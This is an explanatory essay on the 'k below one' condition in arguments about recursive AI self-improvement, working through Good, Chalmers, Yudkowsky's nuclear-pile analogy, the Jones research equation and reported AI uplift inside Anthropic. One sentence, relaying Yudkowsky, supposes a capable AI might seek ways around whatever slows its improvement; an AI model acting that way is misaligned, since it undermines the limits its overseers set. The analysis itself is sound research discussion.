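# The k-below-one condition in arguments about self-improving AI

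## What does it mean for k to be below one?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help make better AI systems, whether or not people still do part of the work. Some writers expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows faster and faster because AI is improving AI. Whether that would happen depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, which some of the literature expresses as a single number, k.

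If engineers make an AI system one percent better and then put it to work on improving itself, k is the further percentage gain it produces. If k is 0.5, the one percent gain produces another half a percent, which produces another quarter of a percent, and the gains soon become negligible. If k is 1, every gain produces another of equal size. If k is 2, the gains double each round. When k is below one, each round of gains is smaller than the last, and the system cannot keep improving at the same pace without outside help, such as human researchers or newly purchased computers.

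### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

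Good's conclusion needs a premise he didn't supply, about how much better each successor is. If each machine can design a better one, the machines go on improving, but their scores can still stay below a ceiling. Suppose a machine with a score of 100 builds a successor that is 10 percent better, which builds one 5 percent better, which builds one 2.5 percent better, with the percentage gain halving each time. The successors score 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and later scores approach about 121. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good's reasoning requires, but none reaches 122.

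The halving percentages are an example from *The Singularity* (2010), in which the philosopher David Chalmers tried to make Good's reasoning rigorous. He stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis amounts to claiming that k is at least one, whereas in the halving sequence k is 0.5.

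Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only until machines reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold gain over human intelligence, and each generation of machines is 10 percent better than the one before, then 49 generations are enough, and k can fall below one after that without harming the argument. He also listed ways the thesis could fail earlier. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, more intelligent systems might turn out not to be better designers, or returns might diminish.

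He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, but replied that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would more likely lead to a next gain well above 10 percent. Even among humans, he argued, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can decide whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. This comparison supports his reply less than it seems to, because it suggests only that ability matters a great deal at one point in a field's history. To estimate k, we would need to know what a second or a tenth step up in ability would return once the earlier steps had used up the easier discoveries.

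The word "proportionate" also causes difficulty. Chalmers noted that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Suppose four machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each is 100 percent better than the last, so k is one. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gains are 100, 50 and 33 percent, and k is below one. A value of k therefore means little unless its author says which quantity it refers to. Chalmers's remedy was to admit only scales that agree reasonably well with intuitive judgements of intelligence. Economists have since turned to a quantity that is easier to specify, algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given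 level of capability. If next year's methods reach the same level with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

### The first nuclear pile

The symbol k comes from reactor physics, and the comparison between minds and reactors is older than Good's paper. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared an idea presented to a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. The disturbance the neutron causes dies away if the pile is below the critical size, but may grow until it destroys the pile if the pile is large enough. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a small proportion can turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical. He said these remarks were not convincing arguments and called them "recitations tending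 to produce belief".

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison numerical in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which describes the pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's group built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom emits more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions one neutron causes. Adding bricks raised k because neutrons then met more uranium before they could leave the pile. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

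On December 2, 1942, the group drew out the last rod a little at a time. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, after each withdrawal the counters clicked faster and the pen recording the neutron level climbed, then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. k rose with each of these steps but stayed below one. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the pen would keep climbing without levelling off, and it did.

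The value of k was now 1.0006, a figure that the Nuclear Museum also gives. Each generation of neutrons was 0.06 percent larger than the previous one, and the level doubled every two minutes. This growth depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of fission neutrons that are "delayed", meaning that they come from the later breakdown of short-lived fission products. The rest are "prompt" neutrons, which come from the fission itself. With only prompt neutrons counted, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky writes that if prompt neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,156 generations in either case. The doubling times differ because the average length of a generation differs, and k does not measure that length.

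In a footnote, Yudkowsky warns that "no argument by analogy is intended" and says he begins with the pile only because it is a simple process that leads up to a more complicated one. He notes that Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, whereas nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve an algorithm for thinking. He also notes that a capable AI system might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, unlike uranium bricks, which do not try to push the cadmium rod back out. The units differ too, since reactor physicists count neutrons, an absolute number, while the k of self-improvement is based on percentage gains.

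### Adding up the rounds

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Begin with a gain of 1. The loop returns k, then k times k, then k times that, so the total is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiply both sides by k and the result is the same series without its first term, kS = k + k² + k³ + ... Subtract this from the original and everything cancels except the 1, which leaves S − kS = 1, or

S = 1/(1 − k).

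The step is valid only when k is below one, because otherwise the terms don't shrink and the series has no finite total. At k = 1, every round adds another 1, so the total grows without limit. It grows even faster when k is above one, because each round adds more than the one before.

| k | Total from an initial gain of 1 | Rounds needed for 99 percent of the total, counting the initial gain |
|---|---|---|
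| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |

A value of k below one can describe very different situations. A loop with k = 0.5 doubles whatever people put into it and is practically finished after seven rounds. A loop with k = 0.99 multiplies the same contribution by a hundred over hundreds of rounds. Percentage gains also compound, which widens the difference. If the first gain is one percent, the final gain is about 10.5 percent at k = 0.9 and about 171 percent at k = 0.99. When k is close to one, a small error in it greatly changes the forecast. Someone who estimates 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 is right that k is below one but underestimates the total by a factor of ten, even before compounding.

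So far the loop has received a single push, but the levelling off in Chicago came from a steady supply of neutrons from outside the chain reaction. In *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, from a handbook on reactor theory, the US Department of Energy gives an example in which a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k = 0.6. The first generation has 100 neutrons. The second has the 60 that these produce plus another 100 from the source, or 160. The third has 96 plus 100, or 196, and the fourth has about 218. The level settles at 250, because 250 neutrons produce 150 in the next generation and the source adds the other 100. If the source then stopped, the level would fall to 150, 90 and 54, and continue towards zero.

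The steady level is the source strength multiplied by 1/(1 − k). In DOE's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons per second gives a level of 2,500 at k = 0.6 and about 71,400 at k = 0.986. Each time the rod in Chicago came out a little further, k moved closer to one with the source unchanged, so the pen climbed to a higher plateau.

In the AI case, the neutron level corresponds to the amount of improvement that arrives in each round. If human researchers contribute a gain of one percent per round and k is 0.6, progress settles at about 2.5 percent per round and does not accelerate. The systems' capability still keeps rising at that steady pace, because a better algorithm remains in use, unlike a neutron, which is gone once it has split an atom. Economists' growth models of research address whether the same number of researchers can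 keep contributing one percent per round after the easy discoveries have been made.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky attached a scenario to each of three ranges of k.

If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that for most interesting problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power, and researchers soon run out of easy improvements. In this scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it accomplishes much less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one. Humans remain cheaper for most skilled mental work, chipmakers no longer have a reason to build new factories, and life continues mostly as before.

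If k is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion". World economic growth has been roughly exponential for many decades, even though many intelligent people reinvest their discoveries, and on this view replacing human intelligence with machine intelligence should not change the pattern. Each AI contributes at most a tiny part of total progress. Growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper, perhaps until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

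The "intelligence explosion" corresponds to a k well above one on short timescales, like a nuclear pile that prompt neutrons alone can sustain. The argument for it begins with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, although Yudkowsky calls his own summary incredibly oversimplified. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to build bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or obtain more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

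Yudkowsky says that these scenarios are points on a spectrum that combines several independent variables into one, and that the steps from the arguments to the scenarios are open to dispute. For example, much of the pessimism in the fizzle scenario comes from assumptions other than k < 1, especially the assumption that AI labour is not worth its cost. A k of 0.9 is also below one, but it would multiply every human contribution by ten, and the world would then be unlikely to continue mostly as before, so the fizzle scenario fits a k far below one.

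His mathematical illustration of the fizzle has such a k. In it, an AI invests an amount of mental work w in improving itself, and the return is the natural logarithm of w. With w = 1,000, the return is about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the work to 1,006.908 and the return to about 6.915, a gain of only about 0.007. A third round adds about 0.000007. Each round adds roughly a thousandth of what the previous one added, because the logarithm has a slope of 1/w, so the sequence has nearly converged after two steps.

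Yudkowsky counts absolute gains here. In percentages the same curve looks less extreme: at w = 1,000, a one percent increase in work raises the return by about 0.145 percent. If the work available in the next round rose in proportion to performance, k would be about 0.145, still well below one. The example also assumes that one more unit of performance supplies just one more unit of work, which a critic could reject. If each extra unit of performance instead multiplied the available work by about 2.718, the base of the natural logarithm, the logarithm would turn that larger amount of work into one further unit of performance, and the gains would never shrink. The value of k therefore depends on how much useful research a better system can do, as well as on the logarithmic returns.

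### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Disputes about k are easily confused with disputes about the term recursive self-improvement (RSI). Cunningham and colleagues say Yudkowsky popularised the term, and plausibly coined it, as an extension of Good's argument. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky applies the term to a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself.

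The term has since taken on several meanings. According to a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, everyone who uses it has in mind some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback is enough. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic apply it to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham records that Clark has also distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human AI researchers and build new systems, from "hard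 RSI", in which a single AI re-engineers itself while keeping its memories and goals.

On the loosest of these definitions, recursive self-improvement is already under way and implies nothing about k. On the definition that requires faster-than-exponential growth, it implies a k above one. Full autonomy is a separate matter, on which Good's "unquestionably" still misleads people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even complete automation of AI research may not lead to an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some scarce input holds up the loop. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even while human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. This does not require full autonomy. A laboratory could have a k above one while still employing a thousand human researchers, or a k of 0.5 with none.

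## Can improvement continue when k is below one?

AI progress can continue indefinitely with k below one, and it can be fast, but it cannot keep accelerating on its own. Its speed depends on outside inputs, mainly human researchers and purchased computing power. If these inputs stop growing, AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If they keep growing, the feedback loop raises the steady rate of progress. If AI systems take over all the research within a short time, several years' worth of progress can happen in one year.

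These results follow from an equation economists use to describe research. The equation also shows whether the same number of researchers can keep contributing one percent per round after they have made the easy discoveries, a question the comparison with a reactor left open.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research makes an economy more productive. For AI research it reads

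Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount by which it rises per year. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity. The constant δ sets the general productivity of research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold.

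The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because some repeat each other's work and all have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort makes improvements arrive about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes about 2.7 times the effort.

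The exponent β stands for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the yearly amount of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ R^λ / A^β.

If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given research effort produces. A team that improved its algorithms by 10 percent a year would improve them by only 5 percent a year once A had doubled. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent. The same researchers can keep contributing the same percentage gain only if β is zero.

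Mathematically, β need not be positive, since earlier discoveries might make later ones easier. However, Cunningham and colleagues point to studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady growth has required more and more research effort, the pattern a positive β produces.

### From research effort to k

Suppose a laboratory raises its research effort by one percent and keeps it there. Improvements immediately arrive λ percent faster, and the laboratory begins to pull ahead of where it would have been. As it does so, it runs into harder problems. For every percent by which A is ahead, its growth rate is β percent lower. The lead stops widening when the two effects cancel, which happens when A is λ/β percent ahead. The returns to research are therefore

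r = λ/β.

With λ = 0.7, a lasting one percent rise in research effort eventually puts A 0.7 percent ahead if β = 1 and 1.4 percent ahead if β = 0.5.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* defines the same number, r, in terms of growth rates. If inputs grow exponentially at g percent, outputs grow at g times r percent. Counting in doublings is safest because large percentages compound. If research effort doubles twice a year and r is 0.5, A doubles once a year. Cunningham and colleagues use this relation to measure r, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady growth.

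The remaining step is the effect of better algorithms on research effort. In Ord's version of the model, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as much AI labour on the same chips. AI labour then equals the computing power set aside for it, K, multiplied by A. Suppose AI labour combines with human researchers H and experimental computing power E as follows:

R = H^0.3 × E^0.2 × (K × A)^0.5.

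Each exponent gives the influence of one input. A one percent rise in AI labour raises research effort by 0.5 percent, however much or little of the other inputs the laboratory has. This is an assumption, and it fails if the inputs cannot replace one another. AI's weight in research, s, is the exponent on A, so here it is 0.5. If X stands for everything the outside inputs H, E and K contribute, the formula shortens to

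R = X A^s.

The three exponents add up to one, so tripling all the outside inputs triples X.

Now a gain can go round the loop. A one percent rise in A raises research effort by s percent, and a lasting s percent rise in research effort raises A by a further s × r percent. This further gain is k:

k = s × r.

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same product with one more factor. They split s into the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities and the effect of capabilities on research effort, because better algorithms help research by making AI systems more capable.

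The further gains depend on the original gain lasting. Suppose a laboratory happens to find a good idea a year early. It is ahead for a while, but its next ideas are harder to find, and with k below one its percentage lead shrinks towards zero. If the laboratory instead hires enough people to put A one percent higher in the long run, and keeps them, further gains of k percent, k² percent and so on follow, bringing the total to 1/(1 − k) percent.

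### If the outside inputs stop growing

Suppose the laboratory stops hiring and buys no more chips, so that X stays fixed. Replacing R with X A^s in the Jones equation gives

Ȧ = c A^(1−m), where m = β(1 − k),

and c collects the constants. When k is below one, m is positive. The equation then has a simple solution, because A^m rises by the same amount, m × c, every year. If A starts at 1, then after t years

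A = (1 + m c t)^(1/m).

A grows without limit as a power of time, and the power is high if k is close to one. But A's percentage growth rate is c/(1 + m c t), which starts at c and keeps falling.

If β = 1, k = 0.5 and A was tripling every year when the outside inputs stopped growing, then c is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, and m is 0.5. A rises by 140 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second, 59 percent in the third and 19 percent in the tenth. The first doubling takes about nine months, the second thirteen and the third eighteen. Each doubling takes 2^m times as long as the one before, or 41 percent longer in this example.

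The table repeats the calculation for other values of k, with β = 1 and a starting pace of one tripling per year.

| k | A eventually grows in proportion to | Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | A after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | t² | 1.41 | 42 |
| 0.7 | t^3.3 | 1.23 | 129 |
| 0.9 | t^10 | 1.07 | about 1,660 |
| 0.99 | t^100 | 1.007 | about 33,600 |
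| 1 | 3^t (exponential) | 1 | about 59,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth in the range below one as "fizzling out". The description suits k = 0 or k = 0.5 much better than k = 0.99. At 0.99, ten years with frozen inputs still produce more than half of what exponential growth would. The change is gradual as k passes one, so the progress of a laboratory at 0.99 and another at 1.01 would be hard to tell apart for years.

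A has no ceiling here because the researchers in the Jones equation keep working, whereas each of Chalmers's machines built one successor and then stopped contributing. The percentage gains of Chalmers's machines halved each time, so they never reached a score of 122. The researchers' yearly percentage gains shrink more slowly, after a long time roughly in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 2, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number. A real ceiling could still exist, because algorithms may have a maximum efficiency. Ord notes that an equation of this kind can fit the early part of a process well and stop fitting as the process nears such a limit.

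World population took less time to double as it grew. By Forethought's figures, it doubled from about 200 million to 400 million over the first 1,100 years CE, from 1.6 to 3.2 billion in the 60 years after 1900, and then to 6.4 billion in another 40. More people meant more ideas for better farming, and better farming could feed more people. By contrast, when k is below one and outside inputs are fixed, each doubling takes longer than the last.

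### If the outside inputs keep growing

AI laboratories have not frozen their inputs, and growing inputs change the result. Because R = X A^s, the growth rate of research effort is the growth rate of X plus s times the growth rate of A. On a path of steady growth, A grows r times as fast as research effort. Writing g for a growth rate, this gives

g_A = r × (g_X + s × g_A).

Moving the terms with g_A to one side and replacing s × r with k leads to

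g_A = r × g_X / (1 − k).

Without the loop, A would grow at r × g_X. The loop multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − k), the same multiplier as in the geometric series, and growth stays exponential.

Suppose r = 1, s = 0.5 and all outside inputs triple every year. If better algorithms contributed nothing to research, A would triple every year too. But k is 0.5, so the loop doubles the growth rate, which means A triples twice a year and grows ninefold. A ninefold rise in A multiplies research effort by the square root of nine, which is three, and the outside inputs multiply it by another three. Research effort therefore grows ninefold, and since r is 1, so does A.

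At k = 0.7 the same outside growth, with r still at 1, would produce a 39-fold rise each year. At k = 0.9 the formula gives a rise of about 59,000-fold. That result is more a reason to doubt the assumptions than a forecast, since s is unlikely to stay constant through changes that large.

Growth doesn't reach the new pace immediately. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 and the loop begins to operate while A is tripling every year. After one year, A is growing at a rate equivalent to 5.2-fold a year. The rate is 7.2-fold after two years and 8.3-fold after three, approaching ninefold. AI progress would accelerate throughout those three years, although k stayed at 0.5. A few years of acceleration are therefore weak evidence that k is above one. A steady exponential trend is equally weak evidence that k is exactly one, because any k below one will produce such a trend if the outside inputs grow exponentially.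 Observing A after those inputs stopped growing would distinguish the cases, but no laboratory has an incentive to run that experiment.

The example also shows how leaving AI labour out of research effort can inflate an estimate of r. A grows ninefold a year while staff and computing power triple, so a researcher who counted only those two inputs would find two triplings of output for one tripling of input and conclude that r was 2, when its true value in the example is 1.

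The human economy offers some support for the claim that growth depends on growing inputs. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same equation for productivity in general, with people as the input. They therefore expect long-run economic growth to be close to population growth, with a maximum of around 3 percent a year, and find that this matches the historical record. They also observe that world economic growth stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century, when population growth was slowing in middle- and high-income countries. They acknowledge, though, that good evidence for choosing between theories of growth is hard to get, and that institutional explanations deserve some weight.

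Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* applies the idea to AI research after full automation. It assumes that computing power continues to grow at a constant exponential rate. Automation then speeds up progress in two ways. First, the supply of researchers grows with computing power rather than hiring, because laboratories can use the added computing power to run more AI researchers and train better ones. Second, the feedback loop multiplies growth by 1/(1 − r_cog), where r_cog corresponds to k and must exceed one for progress to accelerate.

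Suppose researchers and experiments each have a weight of one half, and computing power doubles twice in the time it takes staff to double once. Research effort then goes through 1.5 doublings in that time. If automation lets the supply of researchers grow as fast as computing power, research effort goes through two doublings instead, which is 1.33 times as fast. With r_cog at 0.5, the loop doubles that factor, for a total speed-up of about 2.7.

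Davidson's quick guesses at the inputs gave a 3.3-fold speed-up in software progress. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and increasing computing power for the other half, he calculates, overall AI progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. In his baseline, computing power already grows as fast as it does after automation, but the supply of researchers grows only as fast as the human staff, so he counts the loop's entire effect as new. If AI already does a useful part of the research, some of the speed-up has already happened. Raising k from 0 to 0.7 makes the loop's multiplier 3.3 times as large, but raising it from 0.3 makes it only 2.3 times as large.

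### The jump from full automation

Davidson's two sources of speed-up both concern how fast research effort grows, but full automation could also quickly increase the amount of research effort. Once AI systems can do everything human researchers do, research labour depends on how many copies the available chips can run, which may be far more than the number of people a laboratory could hire. Erdil and Besiroglu argue similarly that rapid automation of the whole economy could cause a large surge in output, which might be temporary.

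This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. After full automation, research effort rises in proportion to A, so s is 1 and k is 0.7. Before automation, A triples every year. Automation makes progress ten times as fast at first, and the outside inputs stay fixed from then on.

Since λ is 0.7, a tenfold jump in speed requires research effort to jump about 27-fold. The starting growth rate c is ten times the natural logarithm of 3, or about 10.99, and m is 1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3. The formula for fixed inputs becomes

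A = (1 + 3.296 t)^(3.333).

At the end of the first year, A is 4.296^3.333, or about 129. At the old pace of tripling every year, A would have taken ln 129 / ln 3 = 4.4 years to reach 129. The same calculation applies to the later years.

| Year after automation | A at the end of the year, starting from 1 | Progress during the year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 860 | 1.7 |
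| 3 | 2,860 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6,910 | 0.8 |

In four years, the laboratory makes about as much progress as it would have made in eight at the old pace, and more than half of it comes in the first year. Its pace falls back to the old one after about 2.7 years and then drops below it. If A had kept tripling every year in the old world, it would have caught up after about eleven years, but that would have required ever-growing inputs, which the automated laboratory in the example doesn't have. If the laboratory's outside inputs kept growing fast enough to triple A every year even without the loop, its pace would settle at about 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3, times the old one.

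*Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a post signed Marlow, reports a similar result from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The note's model yields 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation when r is 0.7, computing power does not grow, and everything else is set to the note author's median values. Davidson credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the general point that automation speeds up progress even without an intelligence explosion.

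The note and the illustration share two assumptions, r = 0.7 and a fixed supply of computing power. The difference between 3.5 and 4.4 years could come from the size of the jump, since an initial speed-up of 6.6 times instead of ten would reduce the illustration's figure to 3.5 years. It could also come from a difference in units. If computing power accounts for half of ordinary AI progress, as in Davidson's calculation, then 4.4 years of algorithmic progress equal only 2.2 years of overall AI progress. Marlow's post doesn't give the size of the jump or specify whether its years measure algorithmic or overall progress, so the two figures agree only in that both are well above one.

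Changing the other assumptions moves the illustration a good deal:

- If automation makes progress five times as fast instead of ten, perhaps because the laboratory was already getting much of its work done by AI, the first year brings 3.0 years of progress.
- If s is 0.5 instead of 1, because experiments still need computing power that better algorithms don't supply, the first year brings 2.9 years and the second only 0.9.
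- If λ is 0.35 and β is 0.5, r is still 0.7, but a tenfold jump in speed now brings 5.9 years of progress in the first year. Getting that jump would be harder, however. The 27-fold rise in research effort would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast, and the first year would bring about 2.5 years.

The last of these shows that two people can agree on r and on how much research effort automation adds, and still disagree about the first year. For a given rise in research effort, r determines how far A eventually rises, but how quickly the gains come and slow down depends on λ and β separately.

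In this illustration, the jump accounts for most of the early progress, and k determines how long that progress lasts. Even with k at zero, a tenfold jump would produce about 2.3 years of progress in the first year. So k being below one does not by itself rule out a year of unusually fast progress. To rule that out, one would also have to argue that automation would be gradual, or that the extra AI labour would add little to research effort.

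### The same letters with different meanings

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that once AI carries out research, the returns to research effort determine the type of growth as well as its pace. Authors agree on this more than on notation, so a number from one work can be badly wrong when used in another's formula.

Reactor physicists calculate k from neutron counts, not percentage gains, so a reactor that goes from 100 neutrons to 200, 400 and 800 in successive generations has a k of 2. The number of neutrons grows by 100 percent each time, so k calculated from percentage gains would be 1. Exponential growth therefore requires a k above one when k is calculated from absolute gains, but a k of exactly one when it is calculated from percentage gains and outside inputs are fixed. This explains part of Yudkowsky's scheme, which associates roughly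 exponential economic growth with a k slightly above one.

Ord uses both k and r for other things. He writes the growth of A as

Ȧ = k A^r.

His k is a rate constant. Doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast, but it can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Whether growth slows or accelerates depends on his r, the power to which A is raised. At r = 0, A grows by the same amount every year. At r = 1/2 it grows as the square of time, at r = 1 it grows exponentially, and above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time.

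For a fully automated laboratory with fixed computing power, Ord derives r = 1 + λ − β. Both this r and the other version, λ/β, are greater than one exactly when λ is greater than β. They therefore always imply the same conclusion about whether growth accelerates, but their values usually differ.

| λ | β | Ord's r = 1 + λ − β | Returns to research, r = λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
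| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The two are equal when λ = β, and also when β = 1, as in the illustration of full automation. They are easy to confuse because comparing them at β = 1 shows no difference.

Ord's r describes how the current speed of improvement responds to a higher A, and it gives the shape of growth when the outside inputs are fixed. The ratio λ/β describes how far A eventually moves, and it is the value to use for k in the multiplier 1/(1 − k). With λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 and full automation, the correct multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3. Using Ord's 0.85 instead would give 6.7 and double the forecast growth rate. The notation can also cause confusion, because Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for the difficulty of finding ideas and use β for the role of capital in the economy.

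The condition "r is greater than one" also applies only when s is 1, because k then equals λ/β. If AI's weight in research is smaller, r must exceed 1/s for k to exceed one. On these assumptions, a laboratory with returns to research of 1.4 would see self-sustaining acceleration after full automation, but its k is 0.7 when s is 0.5.

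## How does human labour enter the estimate?

Human labour affects k through s, AI's weight in research. While people do most of the research, better AI raises research effort only slightly, so s and k are low. As AI takes over more of the work, s and k can rise, and k may be much higher in a fully automated laboratory than it is today.

Measuring s is difficult. In METR's research note, Cunningham and a co-author write that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model. AI companies mostly publish two other kinds of numbers, which readers can easily mistake for s. One is the share of tasks AI performs, and the other is uplift, or how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it.

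### Task share, uplift and s

Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of a team's research time, and AI removes 80 percent of that. Out of every 100 hours of research, coding used to take 30 and now takes 6. The same research now takes 76 hours, so the team works about 1.3 times as fast, which is AI's uplift. AI's task share is 80 percent of the coding, or 24 percent of all the research work.

The value of s depends on how much the uplift rises when the AI improves. If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the new AI removes 90 percent of the coding, the research takes 73 hours. The uplift then rises 4 percent, from 1.32 to 1.37. So s is about 0.06, because 2 to the power of 0.06 is about 1.04.

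A second team's AI removes only 10 percent of the team's total work at first, and 20 percent after the same doubling. Its uplift rises 12.5 percent, from 1.11 to 1.25, so s is about 0.17. This team gets less help from AI than the first, but its s is nearly three times as high.

These examples leave out computing power. When employees report how much more they produce with AI, they describe their own labour, which is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. They argue that if a laboratory spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its weight in research, since otherwise the laboratory could gain by moving money between inputs. With a weight of one third, making labour four times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6.

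### What Anthropic reports about its own research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. This task share doesn't measure how much time engineers save, because they still direct and review the work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

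Anthropic may also be ahead of most AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI research code from 224 organisations and reports traceable AI use in 17 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes). The true share could be higher, because AI use doesn't always leave a trace.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which makes the answers more useful because counting extra work as saved labour would exaggerate the uplift. An engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make the 800 fixes that Claude completed in April 2026, but Claude did not save four years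 of labour if nobody would otherwise have made them.

Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite the fourfold figure from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and risks, and consider it very likely an overestimate. They also cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Even if the figure of four is accurate, it is a level of productivity, whereas s measures a response to improvement. Cunningham and colleagues roughly convert one into the other using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9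 percent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly four.

The comparison is loose, since the fourfold uplift comes from a survey about Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. It also averages over the whole period. If uplift had reached only 1.5 after the first eight points and then four after the next eight, the gain per point would have risen from about 5 percent to 13 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the response probably has been increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But if the reported uplift applies only to human labour, and labour has a weight of one third, the 9 percent gain per point becomes a gain of about 3 percent in research effort.

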